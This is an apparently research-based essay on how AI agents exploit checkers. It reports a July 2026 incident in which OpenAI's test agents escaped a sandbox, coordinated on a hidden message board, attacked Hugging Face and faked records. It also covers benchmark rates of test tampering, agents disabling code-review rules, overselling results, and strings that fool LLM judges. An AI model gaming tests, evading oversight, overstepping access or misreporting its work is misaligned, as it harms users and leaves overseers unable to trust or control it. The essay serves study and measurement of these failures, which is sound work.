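
Active concealment is stronger evidence that an agent knows what it is doing. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to detect and report. It would worry more if a future model showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

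So far, agents seem to deceive or overreach only to get through the task they were given. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the *Frontier Risk Report*, for which METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or to appear to have completed them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

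### How much searching the exploits took

The rates in these evaluations are high, but a high rate can come from a very short search.

| Evaluation | Runs | Exploits or attempts | Routes | New or familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 349 conflicting bug-fixing tasks per model | 54% passed (GPT-5) | Four kinds of exploit | Some built for one test |
| Prasad and colleagues | 1,258 | 57% exploited | One planted per task | Familiar |
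| Jain | 731 | 63% of successes | Mainly web and project history | Familiar |
| Ludwig and colleagues | 900 per model | 61–90% attempted, with internet | Web, history, memory, disk | Familiar |
| Gui | 480 | Nearly every model attempted | Up to 11 kinds on one task | Mostly familiar |
| Early MirrorCode, from Rogero | Not given | About 80% attempted | Various ways to get the rubric | Partly specific to the test software |
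| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 100 tasks | No rate given | At least two | Partly specific to the tests |

Most of these exploits were familiar tricks that a model could try within a few commands. Repeated attempts made little difference even on ImpossibleBench, where the tests were newly altered. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting bug-fixing tasks from 33% to 38%. Most of the exploits therefore did not depend on long trial and error against the checker. The earlier calculations involved millions of attempts, but they assumed that the agent starts with no idea where the flaw is.

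These agents usually had an idea of how to pass because they could read the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the test files, successful exploits fell almost to zero. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from code that the models had generalized to handle unexpected tests. Hiding the tests also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the files read-only preserved honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still use the other three kinds of exploit.

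GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the more effective of these defences. On one METR task, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden test suite. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An agent that can do this doesn't need to guess a worst-case input blindly, because it can first find out what the checker tests.

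## How far did agents go in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to attack it. Most exploits in the evaluations above took a few commands, but this attack grew out of several days of work by hundreds of agents. It is probably the best public evidence of how hard current agents can search.

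*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did, focusing on 7 to 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and published its own account the same day as the report.

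### Impossible tasks and a message board

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking ability. Each task gives the agent a program and one specified vulnerability in it. The agent must use that vulnerability to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, and submit the flag as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is impossible for about 30–40% of the programs. They did not intend to include impossible tasks, but it can be hard to tell in advance whether a vulnerability is usable.

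OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found an unauthorised way to leave messages for others. About 1,200 agents used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

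OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

### A correct answer that seemed too risky to submit

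Within hours of finding one another, the agents had a way to produce the correct flag for any task without hacking the software. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those flags. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts to confirm that they had used the specified vulnerability, which OpenAI's version did not do.

The agents spent the following days trying to defeat it anyway. Many thought that just seeing the flag would disqualify them, which they called being "poisoned". They looked for ways to tamper with the scorer and the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small tests of faked records in about 7% of the transcripts.

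As part of this effort, the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
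| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Access or infrastructure for the group to share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60 of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

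OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' attempts to look up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. If that were the only driver, the attack would be a much larger version of looking up a published bug fix. Agents trying to learn how the scorer worked, however, were studying the checker to find its failure set. I find the investigators' explanation more convincing, because the agents could already produce the answers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the investigators told Fortune nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had obtained the flags legitimately.

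### Confusion and exploitation together

The incident is hard to classify because the agents had a false belief about how to get a score but pursued that score persistently, whereas purely confused behavior serves no goal. Their belief was also fairly reasonable, since the benchmark's own paper describes a check like the one they expected.

The agents were much less confused about the rules. Under their instructions, only the specified vulnerability would count, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One argued that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few agents refused to take part, but ethical concerns rarely changed what the others did.

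A satisficing agent could have submitted the flag on the first day and received full marks. By searching for something better, the agents caused far more damage and gained nothing. OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame", where metagaming means reasoning about how an evaluation or training process assigns scores. At least one agent decided it had done enough. It had prepared an experiment on the scorer, but removed it minutes before submitting, after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might spoil the submission in more than 20%.

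The false belief also spread through the message board, so hundreds of agents made the same mistake. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, this would count as bias rather than incoherence. Their experiments used independent runs, so one agent could not pass its error to another.

The security controls are better evidence about worst-case inputs than the scorer is. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents ran. The agents got out by combining several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Ordinary use would almost never have triggered that combination, so a low failure rate in ordinary use would have been little evidence that the sandbox could contain the agents.

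### What the agents gained by sharing results

Suppose a plan requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of making each one. A single agent makes all three about once in a million runs. If 1,200 agents work in isolation, the chance that any of them makes all three is only about 0.12%. If they share everything, only one agent has to make each discovery, and the chance of getting all three is over 99.99%. Real discoveries are not independent, and the agents did not share perfectly, but this invented example shows that counting attempts can be misleading if we don't also consider whether the agents can communicate.

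Sharing also let the agents learn from experiments that would have been useless to an agent working alone. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it normally never learns how the scorer handled that answer. Some agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had submitted, although this could not help them and could spoil their own results. One of these attempts, with technical help from several other agents, revealed part of the command that ran the scorer.

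In another experiment, an agent volunteered to test a method that might crash its own environment. It never reported back, and over the next ten minutes the other agents became convinced that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. The group lost one member but ruled out a method, whereas an agent working alone would have lost everything it had learned.

Some volunteers had to be persuaded. An agent that coordinated much of the work appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into running risky experiments. Recruiters sometimes pressed hard on agents that already considered themselves poisoned, arguing that these agents had no score left to lose.

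Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group of agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably have missed. They add that, without further experiments, it is hard to know how difficult these milestones were or how much of the coordination helped. Some of it clearly didn't, as when agents duplicated and overwrote one another's work. One agent used very little data to predict confidently, and wrongly, when their environments would next restart. Another gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, received no reply and went ahead.

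### What surprised Cotra

Ajeya Cotra began the investigation expecting something much smaller. Cotra assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, that one agent had launched several helpers, or that OpenAI had been running some kind of multi-agent test. To Cotra, press reports of agents "leaving notes" for one another sounded like a garbled description of something mundane, such as an agent occasionally finding a file another had written. Cotra also assumed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

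The number of agents, the volume of messages and the agents' interest in the scorer all contradicted this picture. Cotra had also not expected agents to risk their own tasks for the group. The team discovered only on its second-to-last day that agents had successfully faked records.

Cotra now considers the incident far more severe than any earlier publicly documented case of misaligned behaviour. Six months before, a typical case was a single agent editing a test or opening a file of answers. To Cotra, the incident feels more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover. Cotra also thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden, unauthorised deployment inside an AI company. The investigation did not test either judgement. The comparison with earlier cases is better supported, and it shows a very large increase in how much agents search.

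### How typical the incident was

Only a small share of the agents took part. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the message board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. But most agents probably never found the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had cheated too much for METR to measure. OpenAI has not said how many agents of each kind it launched, so the 95% figure does not show how much more likely the internal model's agents were to join.

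Both models also ran with reduced safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. Using the instructions and surrounding software from public ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but also an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages that drew agents away from their own goals. The scale was unusual, but agents had already been using a similar message board during training since May. OpenAI wiped that board in early July, and agents built another within days. The internal model had trained while the first board existed, which probably made the idea easier to rediscover. Part of the search may therefore have happened before the evaluation began.

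The investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that it made errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. The final set of transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board.

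OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI withheld how large the agents' budgets were, so outsiders can't calculate how much computation the search used. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt either, so it is unclear how strongly the instructions encouraged agents to keep trying.

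By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to defeat the check they imagined, and there was no sign that they had erased the evidence that they had seen their flags. They might have got further with more time. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think an external process probably ended their runs.

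The investigation also did not cover events after 13 July. Patel (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* that this excluded a later break-in at OpenAI itself, and considers that break-in even more concerning. According to OpenAI, agents running a different internal model regained access to its systems on 19 July using material that earlier agents had left behind, so they did not have to repeat the whole search.

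## How common is exploitation compared with ordinary error?

The Hugging Face attack came from a benchmark with many impossible tasks, and most of the evaluations before it used tasks that tempted agents to cheat. Neither is a good guide to how often agents exploit checkers in ordinary work. To estimate that rate, we need the total number of runs, including those with no exploitation.

Headlines often report how many models cheated rather than how often they did, as in Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). A model that cheats in 1% of its runs has a 95% chance of cheating at least once in 300 runs, so such a headline can be true even if each model cheats very rarely. When NIST reviewed transcripts from 40 hacking tasks, it found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the web in three cases, o3 had done so in one, and no other model had done so.

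### A benchmark that counts failures and exploits

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. Every job had an honest solution. Thaman followed common practice by leaving scoring scripts and related files where the agent could read them, but added no deliberate weaknesses. A grader outside the agent's environment recomputed the right answer. Separately, Thaman used fixed rules to search the agent's logs for six kinds of exploit, such as editing the scoring code or faking an intermediate result.

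In one task, the agent had to find certain ID numbers in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 found a list of the right IDs in a folder that the instructions had not mentioned, and copied them in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, found that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures.

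The table gives results for seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Failed the task | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 20.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.8% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 12.1% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 18.8% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

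On standard tasks, failures were almost four times as common as exploits, averaging 17% against 4.6% across all 13 models. The ratio varies widely between models. GPT-4o failed about 23 times as often as it exploited, while o3 did both at nearly the same rate. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model, had an exploit rate of only 0.6%. The two columns also overlap, since a run can contain an exploit and still end with the right answer, as o3's did when it copied the IDs.

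The two Claude models with no recorded exploits might still exploit a checker in as many as one in 77 tasks, because their 95% intervals go up to 1.3%. Thaman also checked exploit labels by hand, disagreeing with three of 50 flagged runs and finding no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs. With a sample that small, the rules could still be missing exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs, which would roughly double the average rate.

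Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by removing stray files, randomising intermediate outputs, verifying each step, and protecting the grader with stricter checks. Across all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 87.7%, while the success rate changed little, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Each measure alone cut exploits by only 20% to 42%, because an agent that lost one shortcut often still had another.

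### When good behaviour holds

The hard tasks had two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models exploited more on these tasks, including the two that had appeared not to exploit. The rise for either of those two alone could be due to chance, and Thaman relies on the pattern across all the models.

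Exploit rates rose the most in relative terms for the models with low but nonzero rates. Their rates rose to between four and seven times the standard figure, while those of o3 and R1-Zero less than doubled. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore a particularly poor predictor of the rate on hard ones.

Thaman suggests that agents turn to exploits when exploiting becomes simpler than honest work, and that safety training suppresses exploits only below some threshold of difficulty. If so, a model may behave well mostly because honest work is easy. A company that tests its agents on routine jobs and then assigns them harder ones would be relying on an average-case estimate that no longer applies, even without an attacker.

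The data support a rise in exploitation with difficulty, but two difficulty levels are too few to show whether the rise is gradual or happens suddenly at a threshold. The hard tasks also contained more decoy files, which Thaman's hardened environment removes because they could leak information. The hard tasks may therefore have given agents slightly more to exploit, as well as more work to avoid.

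When Thaman linked steps into chains, exploit rates rose sharply once the chains reached five steps. The fifth step is the first whose results the agent cannot verify itself, so agents may take shortcuts partly because they don't know whether honest work will pass, and not only because of the effort it takes.

### Rates for current models

Thaman's models all date from 2025 or earlier. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models, many of them recent, and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon's rate was 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5, and 62.8%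 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Faisal also reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, each model would have had 125 runs, and a single run would account for 0.8%. No whole number of runs out of 125 gives a rate of 4.1%, so some scenarios probably had several variants. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra's score probably comes from only a few incidents. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, is too wide to rank the model confidently against its closest rivals, but easily narrow enough to separate it from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

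An average over scenarios can also hide very different behaviour. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheats in one of every 25 runs in each scenario. A developer could find and fix the first model's specific weakness. The second model could cheat unexpectedly on any task, and an outer loop that ran it 100 times on any one task would produce about four cases of cheating.

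Gray Swan's broad definition of cheating includes tampering with a scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report. That agent may have been careless rather than searching for flaws, and the two problems need different remedies.

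### What happens in real coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues argue in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) that benchmarks may miss much of what goes wrong for actual users. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the AI research organisation Transluce used Claude Opus 5 to read about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work.

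The researchers looked for "monitor evasion", which means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission, and "overselling", which means giving the user a materially more favourable account than the evidence supports. They called a case severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
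|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In one severe case, a project's settings required human review before anyone could merge new code. The agent told the user only that it was merging, switched off the requirement, merged the code and switched the requirement back on. In another, an automatic rule stopped a coordinating agent from writing code itself, so the agent deleted the rule's trigger.

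Such cases involved very little search. Agents often described the bypass as pragmatic, especially when they considered the change minor. They usually had an honest option, such as asking the user, and skipped it to save effort.

The 1.9% comes to about 95 sessions, and almost half came from one user, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules. Without that user, the rate would be roughly 1%. But many sessions contained no check to evade, so the rate among sessions with a real check must be higher. Transluce's near-zero rates in its own sessions are further evidence that the setting matters, although the two sets of sessions differed in their tasks and mix of models.

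The procedure probably misses severe cases more often than it wrongly labels a case severe. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to argue against every severe verdict, but there was no similar check on verdicts that cleared an agent. The researchers also told the judge to treat unknown facts as grounds for a "not severe" rating.

### What 3,607 complaints can show

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents, mainly from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong. A language model sorted 3,607 of these complaints into categories, and a complaint can belong to more than one category.

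| Category | Share of reports | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% | 1,566 |
| Other misalignment | 43.1% | 1,555 |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% | 622 |
| Unauthorised access | 6.6% | 237 |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% | 217 |
| Metric spoofing | 2.4% | 87 |
| Test tampering | 1.2% | 45 |

Exploitation could account for anywhere from 6% to about half of the reports, depending on the definition. A broad definition would include overeagerness, which here covers overriding a safeguard to finish a task. The project's essay of the same name counts overeagerness as a kind of reward hacking. A narrower definition that includes only reward hacking, metric spoofing and test tampering gives at most 349 reports, or 9.7%.

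The figures are also shares of complaints, and nobody knows how many sessions produced the complaints. Because the project did not collect ordinary bugs either, its collection cannot show how common exploitation is compared with ordinary error.

People also report only what they notice. Suppose agents delete important files in 1,000 sessions and quietly weaken a test in another 1,000. If users notice 90% of the deletions but only 10% of the weakened tests, and are equally likely to report either once they notice it, reports of deletions will outnumber reports of weakened tests nine to one. Successful exploits are by nature hard to notice, so 6% looks more like an underestimate. But it could also be an overestimate, because people who post on LessWrong are unusually likely to know the term "reward hacking" and to use it for any disappointing result.

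The labelling also introduces errors, because the model that sorted the reports relied on the user's account, and a frustrated user may not know why the agent did something. If the model wrongly applied the reward-hacking label to 3% of the other reports, about 100 of the 217 would be mistakes. The project published only labels with a confidence of at least 0.9, which may have excluded many borderline cases between exploit and error. About 41% of the incidents did no real damage, and 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm.

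### Working to look successful

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, offers a third reading of such failures in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). In Greenblatt's experience, agents oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking", which means trying to appear successful, sometimes at the expense of succeeding.

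Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and then test some extensions. The model often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. These were usually the harder parts, where a failure would have been visible but an omission was not. When asked directly whether it followed all the instructions, the model typically answers right away that it did not.

Being thorough where others will look and sloppy where they won't differs from satisficing, because an agent that settles for good enough has no reason to treat the two cases differently. It also differs from a determined search for flaws. Greenblatt thinks the behaviour comes from a loose mix of self-serving reasoning and habits that scored well in training, and sees no sign of a coherent hidden goal.

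How hard agents try then depends on how their work is checked. When a task has an automatic test, they must pass it to look successful, so they work hard and sometimes cheat if the task is very difficult. On conceptual or written work, which no program can judge, they "barely try at all", although Greenblatt suspects that this has partly separate causes. An agent with the same underlying tendencies could thus search intensively for a way past a test suite and put little effort into an essay.

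Apparent-success-seeking is a particular problem for a company that uses one model to review another's work. Greenblatt found that write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that an agent had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs that cheated and exaggerated could look better than runs that made real progress. An outer loop that keeps the best-reviewed of 20 runs would then favour the exaggerated runs, even if no single agent searched for anything.

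The evidence is one expert's experience, mostly with two models that Anthropic has since replaced. Greenblatt also uses agents in an unusual way, leaving them to work alone for long periods on very hard tasks, and expects these problems to be much rarer in ordinary software work. That expectation fits Transluce's low rates. Greenblatt acknowledges that it is often unclear whether a failure comes from bad motives or a lack of ability.

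In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. The low rates Gray Swan measured for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are encouraging for the first forecast. But Greenblatt expects similar behaviour to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge, and a benchmark with automatic scoring is unlikely to include much work of that kind.

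### How to tell an exploit from a mistake

An agent's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of exploitation. If an agent writes that a check will block it and then disables the check, there is little doubt that it did so deliberately. But Thaman found a stated rationale for 72% of exploits, counting only models that expose their reasoning, so relying on that reasoning would miss the other 28%. A stated rationale may also be sincere but mistaken. R1-Zero justified its invented accuracy figures as a practical choice under time pressure, and Greenblatt could not tell whether agents believed their excuses for stopping early.

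Transluce tried to avoid this problem by asking whether the agent had any basis for what it claimed. Misreading a test log counts as an error, but reporting a test that never ran counts as fabrication. In one session, a broken tool returned 16 empty answers to questions for the user. The agent made up a decision for each one and saved them as the user's choices, which Transluce classified as severe. However, language models also invent facts when they are confused, so a claim with no basis does not prove that the agent was trying to deceive anyone.

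Testers can also hold back some of the tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, removed up to 10 test cases from each programming problem without telling the agent. A program that hard-codes the visible answers will fail the hidden cases, but so will many genuine attempts with bugs. A genuine attempt that is wrong on one input in 20 has a 40% chance of failing at least one of 10 hidden tests. Hidden tests also miss copied solutions, which pass every case. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model reading the evidence was highly effective at detecting exploitation in unambiguous cases, and that adding hidden tests helped only slightly.

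*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants a shortcut in an established set of command-line tasks and records whether the agent uses it. This avoids relying on human reviewers or AI judges, who can both be unreliable. The method gives a dependable count of one known exploit, but it can't detect exploits that nobody planted, and an agent that uses the shortcut may have thought it was allowed.

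In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that it was taking a test of its ability to play chess. In all 20 runs, the model used a chess engine available on the computer and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning. In all five new runs, the model read the file, did not use the engine, and lost.

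The change suggests that the model had misread an ambiguous instruction, or at least that it will follow a clear one. Five runs are easily enough to show that the rate fell from 100%, but too few to rule out that the behaviour is still common. The model may also have changed its behaviour because the file led it to infer that someone was looking for cheating, which would make the original behaviour look worse.

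Testers can change what the agent believes about its incentives instead of clarifying the rules. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, fine-tuned o3 on different assumptions about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward. Ordinary confusion would not produce this pattern. However, the method requires access to the model's training, and it reveals a general tendency but can't establish whether a particular action was an exploit.

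Repeated runs are only limited help in telling exploitation from honest error, because an agent with a false belief can make the same mistake every time, while a learned exploit may appear in only one run out of 20. The direction of the errors is more informative. If honest errors are independent and equally likely to help or hurt the agent, the chance that 20 of them all make it look better is about one in a million.

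But the honest errors left in an agent's final results may mostly inflate its score, because an agent usually looks for a bug and fixes it after a bad score but has no reason to look after a good one. A tester could distinguish these errors from exploitation by planting a bug that inflates the score. An agent that notices the bug and stays silent is exploiting it, while one that never notices has failed to check a result that looked good.

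## How does training on outcomes change the balance?

If a bug helps an agent, the agent gets the same score whether it hides the bug or never notices it. Outcome-based reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, so it makes both behaviours more common. Over a long training run, a model can start to routinely use a flaw it first hit by accident.

Training can increase exploitation by making a model better at finding flaws, by making it more inclined to use them, or by teaching it a specific exploit, which it can then use without searching. All three raise the measured exploit rate, but they call for different responses. If an agent only repeats an exploit it learned in training, fixing the flaw behind it solves the problem, but an agent that has become better at finding flaws or more inclined to use them will probably look for another.

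### From one attempt in 10,000 to one in two

In a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model attempts each task several times and a checker scores the attempts. Training then makes the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

Suppose a model tries a certain exploit once in 10,000 attempts. The exploit always scores 1, while honest attempts average 0.2. In an idealised version of training, each update multiplies the odds of the exploit by e raised to the score difference times a step size. With a step size of 0.1, that factor is e^0.08, or about 1.083. After n updates, the odds are

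(1/9,999) × e^(0.08n).

| Updates | Share of attempts that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 58 | 1% |
| 115 | 50% |
| 173 | 99% |

Before training, an outer loop would need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of producing the exploit at least once. After 115 updates, the model's weights store the result of that search, so a single attempt has the same chance.

How quickly the exploit becomes more likely depends on the average reward for honest attempts. If that average were 0.8 instead of 0.2, the exploit would need about 460 updates to reach a 50% probability.

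The example assumes that the checker always accepts the exploit, that nobody fixes the flaw and that honest attempts don't improve. Its least realistic assumption is that every update strengthens the exploit, whether or not any attempt used it. Real training learns only from the attempts that the model actually makes, so **an exploit that never occurs can't become a habit, however well it would have scored.**

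### How often a model has to hit the flaw

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how much this matters. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve maths problems and used other language models as judges to compare its answers with the correct ones. Most of the judges had serious flaws. Some would accept a lone curly bracket or just the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer.

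The small model almost never produced such answers on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 initial responses matched any of 14 known types of exploit, and no exploit took hold in control runs of 300 updates. The researchers therefore planted the exploits in the examples they used to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

Each exploit can be scored by multiplying how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In the main experiments, an exploit took hold in 12 runs, and the first to do so was always the one with the highest score. The exploit that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six of those runs. A flaw that a tester would consider the worst may therefore go unused because the model rarely finds it.

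Exploits were rewarded between 234 and 804 times before they took hold, which the researchers defined as a lasting rise of at least five percentage points in how often the exploit appeared in the model's test answers. The waiting time was roughly inversely proportional to how often the exploit earned rewards, so one that earned them half as often took about twice as long. Rarity causes much less delay in the idealised formula, where making an exploit 100 times rarer adds only 58 updates.

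This difference matters for worst-case inputs because a training run of 10 million attempts would include a one-in-10,000 exploit about 1,000 times, but a one-in-a-million exploit only about ten times. If larger models need roughly as many rewards as this small one, training will turn fairly rare exploits into habits but have little effect on the rarest ones. Those would become a risk only if the model got better at working them out.

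A model can also learn exploits from its training examples, which often come from other models. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which exploits made up only about 1% of such examples, and reinforcement learning then brought the behaviour back.

Exploits became established only on hard problems, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight tries. On those problems, an accepted exploit was often the only success in its group of attempts, so it received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement as on easy problems. In the idealised example, too, an exploit spreads faster when honest attempts rarely succeed.

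*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured the time to even odds directly, recording the first update at which at least half of the attempts were exploits in 325 training runs on programming problems with two known loopholes. A higher starting rate did not always mean reaching that point earlier, and repeated runs of the same setup reached it at different times. Sampling more attempts per problem made it come sooner, as did ordering the problems from easy to hard. The figure of 115 updates is therefore only an illustration, and the starting rate alone would not be enough to predict the real number.

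### What training runs have found

Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered a flaw of this kind when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct even though it had the right answer for comparison. Nobody had planted these exploits. Real solutions often begin with such phrases, so the model probably only had to stop early.

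The researchers then tried ten nearly empty answers on a range of judges. On one set of general questions, the answer "Thought process:" passed 67% of the time with the judge from the failed run, 29% with GPT-4o and 0.5% with Claude 4.

Ordinary testing would probably miss this flaw, because a judge rarely receives an answer with nothing in it. Six of the judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments had an accuracy of 93% to 99% on the small model's ordinary answers, counting right and wrong answers equally. Two closely related judges among them had accuracies of 98% and 93%. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one run. A developer who chose between the two on average-case performance would have picked the more exploitable judge.

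Some newer judges still have such flaws. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted a lone curly bracket on 85% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B, released the same year, accepted each of the 14 planted strings on at most 1.5%.

Zhao and colleagues repaired their judges by training them on 20,000 solutions cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong, along with 160,000 ordinary examples. On the general questions, the two new judges accepted nearly empty answers at most 0.2% of the time. On another set, the larger judge still accepted a single comma as an answer 5% of the time.

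A judge that can sometimes be fooled may still be good enough for training. According to Lyu and colleagues' analysis, training strengthens an exploit only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's other answers. If 20% of ordinary answers pass, training will discourage the model from answering with a comma that passes 5% of the time. The judge doesn't need to reject the comma on every question, as long as honest answers pass more often. However, a model might learn to recognise the questions on which the comma works.

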